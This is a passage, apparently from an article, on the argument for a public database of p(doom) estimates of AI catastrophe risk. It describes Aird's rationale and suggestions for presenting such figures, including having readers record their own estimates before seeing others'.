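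But Aird thought that even poor estimates are probably better than words such as "plausible", which can hide enormous disagreements. Declining to compile estimates also wouldn't stop them from circulating. Aird allowed that the database might be worse than having no public estimates, but argued that it should be compared with the few scattered figures that would exist without it, which people sometimes treat as the final word. That comparison favours the database, because Hubinger's estimate reached a vast audience in September 2026 without the help of any list, and someone who has just read it is better off also seeing that other informed people say 1% or 90%.

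Aird put a link to a blank spreadsheet above the link to the database, so that people could write down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's. Anyone who publishes a list of p(doom) figures could likewise ask visitors for their own estimates before showing them any. They could also state, for each entry, what outcome and date the number refers to, whether it is the person's own impression or an overall view that takes other people's opinions into account, and whose estimates the person had seen.
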